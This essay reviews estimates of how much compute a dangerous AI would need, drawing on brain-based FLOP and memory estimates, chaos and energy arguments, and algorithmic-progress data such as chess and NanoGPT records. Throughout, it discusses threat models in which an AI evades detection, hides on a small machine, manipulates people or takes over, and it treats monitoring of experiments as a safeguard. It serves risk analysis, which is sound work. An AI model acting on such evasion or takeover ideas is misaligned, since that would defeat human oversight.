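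An AI that cannot calculate an answer can still run experiments. titotal accepts this, and thinks the need for experiments matters mainly because it would slow the AI down and make it harder to stay hidden. Experiments need premises, staff and a cover story, they go wrong, and each one gives people a chance to notice. Watching for them could therefore be a useful safeguard, separate from limiting computing power, since an AI on a gaming PC might direct a laboratory about as well as the same AI in a data centre.

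### Chaos, prediction and control

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (AI Impacts, 2023) that an AI with unlimited computing power would still have to obey the laws of physics, and would soon reach a limit on what it can predict wherever chaos amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty. They suggest that some human behaviour may be beyond that limit, because neurons can behave chaotically. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that errors in chaotic brain activity typically grow on a timescale of less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original.

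If so, it is absurd to imagine an AI taking over by saying something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a long chain of consequences that ends with its factories getting built. Manipulating people by testing messages on simulations of them would also be harder. But an AI might still predict how people tend to behave, and it could be better at that than anyone now alive, so AI Impacts doesn't conclude that people would be safe. The group also doubts a suggestion by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

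The main objection is that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. AI Impacts itself observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that reliably return it. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, commenters add that the best players can keep going for days, until they are too tired. One commenter cites a pendulum that stays balanced upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough. Fast feedback can replace long-range prediction and may need very little computation.

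*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that people also live among chaotic systems and still make plans that work. It argues that limits on prediction would protect humanity only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more simply that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Stephen Wolfram's work on "computational irreducibility" leads to a similar view. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that for many processes, neither an AI nor anyone else has a general way to find the outcome faster than by working through every step. But such systems always contain "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* he suggests that brains rely on these pockets to get by.

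Weather forecasting shows how much a shortcut can achieve. Forecasting from past data alone was once estimated to require about 10^30 years of records. Current AI models train on about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many measures, using a small fraction of the computation. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute much of this success to the coarseness of the training data, which lets the models learn the average effect of small, fast disturbances without tracking each one. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version does so for only 2.0 days.

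Even the two-week limit is in some doubt. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, another AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had happened. Across 732 start times in 2020, the average error at ten days fell by 86%, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. This required knowing the outcome, and nobody has shown how to find such starting conditions in advance. When they gave the same conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws.

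*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI weather models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. A long forecast from a model with that flaw is weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead. The limit on exact prediction may therefore well hold, but the estimate of how much data a useful forecast requires was wrong by a factor of more than 10^28.

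### Electricity and chips

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need far more electricity than industrial society can supply. They multiply four numbers:

power needed = E × f × G × s

E is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts, and f is the factor by which computers are less efficient than brains. G is the number of people whose combined thinking the AI must beat. They set it at 8 million, assuming that 1% of humanity does the planning and spends a tenth of its time on it. The margin of victory, s, is 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. With these values, the AI would need 7.8 × 10^22 watts. In a more optimistic case, the AI has to beat only one person and runs a thousand times as efficiently as a detailed brain simulation.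 It would still need about 10^13 watts, eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which they take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Its computer used 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it at the same speed would take 2.7 gigawatts. But the calculation of f contains two errors. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2 × 10^8, not 9 × 10^8, and eight hours per second is a slowdown of about 3 × 10^4, not 3 × 10^5. With both corrected, the optimistic case needs about 0.23 × 10^12 watts. That is a fifth of US capacity, or nearly 190 times the power of Colossus 2, which is enormous but no longer obviously impossible.

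A bigger problem is the assumption that an AI must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of the brain. A circuit-by-circuit simulation of a new chip runs many thousands of times slower than the chip itself, but nobody concludes that arithmetic needs as much energy as the simulation uses. Stiefel and Coggan reply that intelligence has no shortcuts, and they don't accept success in limited areas as evidence of a shortcut.

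Some programs from 2026 are hard to reconcile with that view. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a way to train a 32-billion-parameter model to work on a company's private code. At one byte per parameter, such a model fits on a single H100, which draws at most 700 watts. The corrected equation gives 78 gigawatts for matching one person, even with the thousandfold saving. The coding model does not match a whole person, but a dangerous AI might not need to.

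Tim Dettmers, known for methods that fit large models onto small machines, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that hardware will prevent AGI. He objects to people who treat superintelligence as a purely abstract idea. "Computation is physical," he writes in a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025). Moving data to the processor takes time and energy, and both increase with distance, so a chip cannot have memory that is both very large and very fast. He thinks that graphics chips stopped giving much more performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from one-off changes such as less precise arithmetic, and manufacturers have nearly run out of those. Because each equal step of progress requires multiplying the amount of hardware, he expected only a year or two more of scaling.

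A year later, the record for the largest data centre was still doubling every seven months, but much of that growth came from buying more chips, the expensive route Dettmers describes, so it doesn't refute him. Another researcher, Dan Fu, gave a different reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), arguing that developers waste most of the hardware they have. By Fu's figures, training uses about 20% of a chip's capacity and running a model often uses less than 10%.

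If chips never improved again, the most powerful AIs would be limited, but we still wouldn't know how much hardware a dangerous one needs. Dettmers, for example, began with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model kept miscopying the names of functions, so he added a search for the closest match, then repaired other errors of form. Its score rose to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o was getting with the tools of the time.

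### Proven limits and best known methods

The figure of 10^13 years for a 128-bit key assumes that the attacker has to try the keys one by one. This is provable for an idealised cipher that reveals only whether a key is correct, provided the attacker has no quantum computer. But real ciphers are published formulas, and nobody has proved that any standard cipher lacks a shortcut. For AES, the most widely used cipher, the best published attack on a 128-bit key still takes about 2^126 steps. For Triple DES, an older cipher with 168-bit keys, a known attack takes only 2^112 steps instead of the 2^168 needed to try every key.

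The computing power needed by the best known method is an upper bound on what a task requires, and it can fall whenever someone finds a better method. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. RSA is an encryption system that is secure only if large numbers are hard to split into their prime factors, which nobody has proved. One weakness gets round older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. Standards bodies had told users to abandon keys of that length years earlier, so the findings were not a collapse of modern encryption, but they show why a claimed limit on what AI can do should not depend on people having failed to find a better method.

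The seventh-power rule in chemistry also applies to only one method. In 2013 Frank Neese and colleagues applied a version of CCSD(T) to an entire protein of 644 atoms by approximating or leaving out most interactions between distant electrons. The pinball limit, however, follows from the geometry of the table and the physics of measurement, so no program can remove it, although a player with flippers can avoid it.

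Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern only exact answers to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, but for ordinary distances a fast method guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. In 2006, a team found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 points. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) accepts that no AI will solve the problems that mathematicians have proved unsolvable. But he points out that an AI doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems, from easy to very hard.

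Attackers rarely have to solve the hard version of a problem. In 2008 a researcher discovered that a faulty random-number generator in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had been producing only about 32,000 different cryptographic keys of each type and length, few enough for an attacker to try them all on a laptop. The NotPetya malware spread through stolen passwords and a known flaw in Windows, without breaking any encryption. Likewise, someone who wanted to start a pandemic could begin with an existing pathogen, and the help they needed from a model would be explanations of laboratory techniques, which require no molecular simulation.

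## Estimates drawn from the human brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If researchers could work out how much computation it does, they would have an upper bound on the minimum computation needed for human-level thought. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs. If the only bridge you know contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

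The argument assumes that ordinary computers can perform any mental task a brain can. Most scientists accept this, although a few think the brain relies on quantum effects. Carlsmith also assumes enough memory and bandwidth, so his figures alone don't establish which actual machines would be sufficient. Someone also has to create the program. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to a passage reproduced in *Moore's Law*, a wiki page, computers reached the speed he expected two years early, but no such AI appeared.

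An estimate of the brain's computation does not show how far below it the true minimum lies. Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. For those tasks, the minimum would be near the brain's figure. But a dangerous AI needs only some of a person's abilities, and nobody knows whether those are the ones that take a lot of computation.

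### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that send electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike travels to thousands of synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each one it pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing, by an amount that changes with learning. The method multiplies three quantities:

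| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP needed per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Spikes use a lot of energy, which limits the average firing rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the entire brain normally consumes. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed about that rate for the whole brain. Direct recordings may also overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells.

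One FLOP per spike is enough if all that matters is adding the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron. The allowance of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications, such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed standard model, take about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the whole brain, while the simplest models need only about 10^13. Learning probably increases the total by a modest factor, since the usual way of training an artificial network roughly doubles the computation needed to run it. Other signals in the brain seem slower or rarer. For example, a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptides, a type of signalling molecule. Glia, the brain's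 other cells, are about as numerous as neurons but use only about 3% as much energy each.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of one H100, is more likely than not enough to match the human brain. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, offers some support for that ceiling. At body temperature the limit is 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, and on ordinary hardware a single FLOP erases many bits. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, partly because a device can in principle compute without erasing anything.

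Moravec reached a similar figure from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, instead of from synapse counts. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10^9 calculations a second, and scaled that up to 10^14 for the whole brain. The scaling works only if the retina is typical of the brain, and nobody knows whether it is. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also take far more computation than he allowed.

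Most published estimates multiply the same quantities, so their agreement is weak evidence that the approach is right. Neuroscientists still don't know what task most of the brain's circuits perform. They have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of a worm, *C. elegans*, since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, the chip that the Commodore 64's processor was based on. Although they could observe everything inside the chip, these methods didn't show how it processed information.

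### The case for one gaming PC

Byrnes revises these figures downwards in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He wants to know what it would take to run, not train, an AI that can do science as well as von Neumann, three years after the method for building one becomes widely known. The ambitious target adds little to the hardware if the brain argument works, because healthy human brains differ in size by a factor of two at most. His estimate goes as follows:

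1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses. The figure of 10^15 seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk, and from treating every neuron as if it had as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex.
2. Spikes arrive at a typical synapse closer to 0.1 times a second than once, so the total is between 10^13 and 10^14 a second.
3. Each arrival needs about one FLOP. In one model that Byrnes finds plausible, a neuron responds when a whole cluster of neighbouring synapses fires together. A computer can check that with simple logic and much less than one FLOP per spike.
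4. A program that used the brain's methods directly, without simulating neurons, might need only a hundredth as much computation.

Even before the last step, the total is at most 10^14 FLOP/s, which Byrnes calls a very conservative upper bound. He puts an RTX 4090 at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100, but he offers an analogy. The Super Nintendo games console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a 3,000-megahertz PC, while 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could play the same games with small flaws. Perfect imitation therefore needed about 120 times the clock speed. It is unclear how well this analogy applies to brains. The factor matters because, without it, the top of his range slightly exceeds the card's peak speed, which real programs don't reach.

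Byrnes is 75% confident that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 could run such an AI at human speed. He is 85% confident that a single high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. Both percentages are judgements. At least one critic, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), argued for a thousand times as much computation, the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. That comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s.

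Byrnes also lists the ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some important principle that lets the brain run on little computation, make up for it with scale, and not discover the principle within a few years. He ranks problems nobody has thought of second, and the possibility that his argument about memory is confused third. He thinks it least likely that people will build something needlessly complicated, in which only a small part is necessary, and fail to notice. Something similar happened before 2017, when language models combined a technique called attention with other machinery that turned out to be unnecessary.

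### How much a brain remembers

An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. If an AI needed several bits for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, it would need tens of terabytes, and a single gaming PC would not be enough, however fast its graphics card was. But Byrnes argued in 2023 that an adult's learned information comes to no more than about 10 gigabytes.

Byrnes started from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which he guessed could fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guessed that it knew 100 times as much as any one person about the things such models know, like vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. A person's share of that knowledge would then take up about 1 gigabyte. That share seems to occupy at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also comes to 10 gigabytes, and Byrnes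 thought that rate was, if anything, too high. A commenter objected that the estimate assumes what it needs to prove, that a 2022 language model already contains everything required for human-level language.

Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is only about a thousandth of a bit each, whereas one study of real synapses found that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits. Byrnes attributes the gap to synapses performing calculations as well as storing information. If a thousand calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses to store it. For example, the visual cortex apparently has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, while a computer can store the method once and apply it everywhere.

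In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American savant who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. With good compression the books might take up 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which compress badly. Byrnes said that the change made little difference to his conclusions, because he had already allowed some slack. But 100 gigabytes is too much to fit on an RTX 4090, as 10 would. The rest would have to go in the PC's ordinary memory, which the card can read only at a small fraction of the speed of its own.

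The card can read its memory at about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, or 100 gigabytes 10 times a second if it could hold that much. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires reading through all of memory nearly so often. If people searched their whole memory with every thought, they would never need reminding. Someone looking at a painting might not connect it with a drawing a friend made in eighth grade until the friend mentions it, and then see the resemblance at once. Most knowledge seems to go unused until something prompts its recall, so a program could perhaps keep most of it in slower storage.

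The 2024 corrections also suggest that a brain may need far more capacity to learn than to store what it has learned, because it keeps track of huge numbers of half-formed hypotheses, nearly all of them false. This would explain why developers get better small models by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes guesses that fewer than 1% of the signals at synapses involve updating these hypotheses, so an AI could usually run from the compressed version. But he thinks a real AGI would have to keep learning while it worked, so it would need the extra capacity at least some of the time.

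### The case for a thousand chips

Jacob Cannell, who writes on LessWrong about brains and computer hardware, thinks there is good reason for the brain's huge number of synapses. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he concludes from physical calculations that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a device of its size. For example, the energy needed to send a bit along a wire is proportional to the distance. A synapse that multiplies signals with about 8-bit precision also needs roughly 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer, noise would drown out the result.

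Yudkowsky, by contrast, has put the gap at about a factor of a million. The reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* also disputes Cannell's physics. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes near Landauer's limit. He notes that the nerves that signal a leg to kick use far more energy than the message requires. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared Cannell's wiring figures with an ordinary network cable. The cable carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres for 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is less energy per bit and per metre than Cannell's formula seems to allow.

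Energy efficiency, however, has little bearing on whether a small computer can run a dangerous AI. Byrnes calculates that even at 1,000 times the brain's power consumption, the electricity would cost about $2 an hour. Cannell's argument about memory matters much more. He estimates that each synapse stores about 5 bits, so 10^14 synapses would store about 60 terabytes. A single graphics chip of 2021 could do the brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 chips. He expects training to need about 1,000 chips for the same reason. Together, those chips could run about 1,000 copies of the same mind, since every copy can use the same stored connections.

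In the comments on Byrnes's post, Cannell added that the RTX 4090's advertised speed is misleading. The card reaches about 10^14 FLOP/s only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. In any patch of cortex, most possible connections don't exist, so most of a graphics chip's multiplications would be by zero. He put the real requirement at about 10^17 FLOP/s. A single mind would also use each stored number only once each time it was read from memory, while a thousand copies running together could share each reading. The single mind would therefore need to read about 10^14 bytes a second, the combined memory bandwidth of 100 such cards.

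He doesn't think compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 gigabytes would help, because compact storage is slow to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A much larger table would give the answer in a few steps. If the brain similarly uses extra memory to save computation, shrinking that memory will increase the computation needed.

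Byrnes tested that idea against GPT-3, which has far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. If the brain used its extra synapses to save computation, it should do much more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3. He assumed that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds and that language and general concepts occupy a tenth of the cortex. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, such a thought would take 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that a comparable step of GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11, a tenth as much. Cannell recalculated GPT-3's figure as 8 × 10^11 and noted that the brain's could be as low as 3 × 10^11, which makes them roughly equal. Neither calculation shows the brain saving vast amounts of computation, which counts somewhat against Cannell's view. But GPT-3 was much less capable than a person, so the comparison is not conclusive.

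Even if Cannell is right, the minimum is not very large. He estimated that the 1,000 chips would draw about a megawatt, while Epoch AI's list of data centres becomes incomplete below about 100 megawatts. Newer chips also have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so about 210 of them would hold 60 terabytes. Cannell also agrees that what is missing is knowledge of the brain's algorithms. He wrote that with this knowledge, people could already have trained such a system on the hardware of the time.

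### Much lower and much higher estimates

Yudkowsky has remarked that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thought onto a 286, which carried out one or two million simple instructions a second. This implies that the brain's 10^14 operations a second are at least 50 million times more than necessary. He also guessed that human ingenuity might eventually achieve the same on a home computer from 1995, which implies a factor of about a million. Byrnes could find no written argument for either claim.

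The best evidence that a small system designed for a task can outperform people at it comes from chess. In 2018 Christiano observed that a program can play chess much better than any person with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. By Byrnes's rough count, such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. People once thought chess required the full power of the human mind, but evolution never selected humans for skill at chess or science. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but says it isn't clear how much better. He finds it conceivable that a mind no cleverer than a crow could outcompete humans at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

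Memory is the main obstacle to going as low as a 286, which can address only 16 megabytes. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for human-level work with so little stored knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work out missing facts as needed. He doesn't pursue the question because an AI that fits on a gaming PC is already impossible to keep track of in practice.

At the other extreme, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued in 2023 that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Matching that would take 100,000 to a million H100s for each mind, or $200,000 to $2 million an hour if each chip rented for $2 an hour. Even Colossus 2 could run only one to 15 such minds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were estimating the chance that AI would do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They gave running costs a 16% chance of falling far enough, assuming that earlier steps, such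 as inventing the algorithms, succeeded. They also conceded that an AI might need far less computation than a brain, because its designers face fewer constraints than evolution did.

Figures that high are reasonable if each neuron is itself a complicated computer. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer artificial network to copy a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. Carlsmith estimates that networks of this kind, including some that imitate cells in the retina, take between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. The top figure, multiplied by 100 billion neurons, gives 10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers arrived at the same total in 2015 by counting possible computations in the neurons' branches. But Beniaguev's network had to reproduce everything the simulated neuron did in response to random inputs, whether or not it matters for thinking. Like the perfect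 console emulator, it may therefore use much more computation than a good-enough version would. Apart from this result, Carlsmith found little positive evidence that the branches change the estimate dramatically.

Forecasters' estimates fall between these extremes. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how much computing power it would take to replicate human intelligence at roughly human speed. When Byrnes checked in 2023, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. By 2025, Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019) had 126 forecasters and a median of 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The middle half of the forecast ran from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a more than 100,000-fold range.

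Byrnes considers the 2023 median at least 3,000 times too high, and he found only one forecaster who gave a specific argument for such a large number. But the forecasters may have been estimating for a different kind of AI than Byrnes was. To count under the forecasting question, an AI must pass a strong version of the Turing test, and Byrnes thinks an enormous language model might do that by brute force without being able to invent new science.

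| Estimate | FLOP/s | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, for human ingenuity | up to 10^8 | about 16 megabytes | a 1995 home computer |
| Byrnes | 10^14 or less | 10 to 100 gigabytes | a gaming PC |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 probably enough | no estimate | one H100, if memory allows |
| Metaculus, median | 1.6 × 10^17 | no estimate | 160 H100s |
| Cannell | 10^17 on graphics chips | about 60 terabytes | about 1,000 chips of 2021 |
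| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | no estimate | 100,000 to a million H100s |

The lowest and highest rows differ by a factor of at least 10^12. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's activity a good program could leave out. More precise measurements of neurons would not settle that disagreement by themselves.

### Training in a human lifetime

The human brain also gives an estimate of how much computation learning takes. A newborn can become a competent young engineer in twenty years, or about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s uses about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. At peak speed, one RTX 4090 would take about 24 years to do that much arithmetic, 100 of them would take about three months, and Colossus 2 would take 42 seconds. If anyone found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, a small company could train a human-level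 AI without a data centre.

No current training method comes close to the brain's efficiency. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, five times as much as a human upbringing, and produced something far less capable than a young engineer. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much computation as 1,600 upbringings. Raising the engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as the engineer's brain then does in a year of work, while Byrnes quotes an estimate by the analyst Holden Karnofsky that the ratio for AI is several hundred million. *Moore's Law* describes a forecast by Cotra in which an AI that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s needs about 10^33 FLOP of training, equivalent to running it for three billion years.

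One possible reason, suggested by Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, is that early humans could not live long enough to train so large a brain fully. According to a rule of thumb from 2022, developers get the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter, a brain would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, or about 20 million years of experience at three tokens a second. Byrnes sees some truth in Shulman's idea but doubts that it is the main explanation. People's skills often level off after years of practice, while a network that had barely begun its training would be expected to keep improving. He also suspects that the cortex learns too differently for the rule to apply.

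Cannell thinks the brain and large language models balance network size against data in opposite ways. The brain can form synapses easily but gets little experience, so it uses a huge network and learns a lot from each example. Developers have plenty of text but little memory on each chip, so they train smaller networks on far more data. By his estimate, the language areas of the brain use 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP over about 30 years, while GPT-3 used at least 30 times as much and read nearly 1,000 times as many words. If he is right, a network trained with as little computation as the brain uses would be too large for a gaming PC unless it was compressed after training.

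A newborn also inherits the results of evolution, which the lifetime figure leaves out. Some researchers think evolution has tuned the brain's learning methods so finely that engineers will struggle to match them. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much less than a large language model, so it could contain an excellent learning method but not an adult's knowledge. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the important parts of that method by trial and error, though the failed attempts would also use computing power.

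Learning can take time as well as computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 40% chance that, by 2043, anyone would find a way for AIs to learn faster than people, even if the basic algorithms existed. Many skills take people years to learn because each attempt depends on the result of the last. Colossus 2 could do a human lifetime's worth of computation in under a minute, but an AI learning to grow cells in a laboratory would still have to wait for them to grow.

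## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Comparisons with the brain suggest that people could build a capable AI with much less computation than they use now, but they don't show how soon. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance as methods and data improve. Researchers measure it by running new software on old or small machines, or by comparing models of similar ability released at different dates. Estimates for language models range from a 1.6-fold to a 60-fold reduction in compute per year, largely because researchers measure different things.

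### Chess on an old PC

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips made for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post from 2020, describes a test of how old a computer could be and still do the same with modern software. A "hardware overhang" exists when computers are already fast enough for some ability and only the software is missing.

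Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played 10,000 matches against older programs and against slowed-down versions of itself that could examine fewer positions per game. Old benchmark results gave the computer speed each version represented, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and roughly when such computers went on sale.

Stockfish 8, a chess program, had an Elo rating of about 3,400 at the speed of a 2019 PC, about 100,000 MIPS. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level. A 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS, so an ordinary PC could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had known how to write the program. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish 8 at about 3,000 on a typical PC of 1997 and concludes that better software was worth about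 ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

The test gave every version the same amount of memory, which makes the oldest machines look better than they were. Even so, the advantage of modern software shrank on 386-era PCs, because a very slow machine can't do much with any program. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, was less suited to old hardware. It needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, and some of the larger networks might not run on old PCs at all. The author guesses that the total reduction in compute will stay below a factor of 1,000. Yudkowsky's 286, at one or two MIPS, would still be at least 34 times too slow to play at Kasparov's level with Stockfish 8.

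Chess has fixed rules and a clear score, so programmers can test a small change by playing thousands of games. Stockfish's developers did this for years on volunteers' computers. The speed of a 486 measures only the computation available during a game, so it leaves out all of this testing.

Designers have also used a clear score to help shrink programs for visual puzzles. In ARC-AGI 1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of a public set of these puzzles, as many as some language models with billions of parameters. Its developers trained it only on ARC puzzles and designed it around two-dimensional grids. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours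 on one H100, or at most about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP. But the model solved only about 17% of the puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI 2.

These programs are small partly because their designers could leave out everything the task didn't need. Nobody knows what an AI could leave out and still direct a laboratory or evade capture for months, so compute may not fall as much for those abilities as it did for chess.

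### Racing to train a small GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a server with eight H100s. The model has to reach a loss (average prediction error) of 3.28 on unseen web text, about what the smallest version of GPT-2 achieves. At that loss, the model roughly gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 27.

METR (2026) counted 77 training-speed records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Techniques taken directly from published papers and software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for a further factor of 3.0, and ideas that contestants invented themselves for a factor of only 1.6. Switching to one newly released library made training 30% faster.

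METR (2026) estimated in July that each additional 1% improvement would cost very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that price, halving the time again would cost about $170,000. In October, one idea cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, an improvement that would have cost about $440,000 at METR's price.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) explains how the record-setting model works. The server's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that appear only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record-setting model has a loss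 of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the gain, however, comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

The new record is 400 times as fast as the starting point, but a table of familiar phrases probably does little for reasoning. The table also takes up memory that the model's parameter count doesn't include.

The contest's yearly rate depends on the start date. The first entry used methods close to those of 2019, so in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, spreads the gains up to early 2026 over the seven years since GPT-2. On that basis, the FLOP needed fall about 1.6-fold a year. The contest keeps the training text fixed, and Gundlach estimates that including improvements in data would raise the rate to about 2.2-fold. The same calculation with Brunborg's record gives a fall in training time of about 2.4-fold a year, even without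 counting better data, so a single trick can change the trend considerably.

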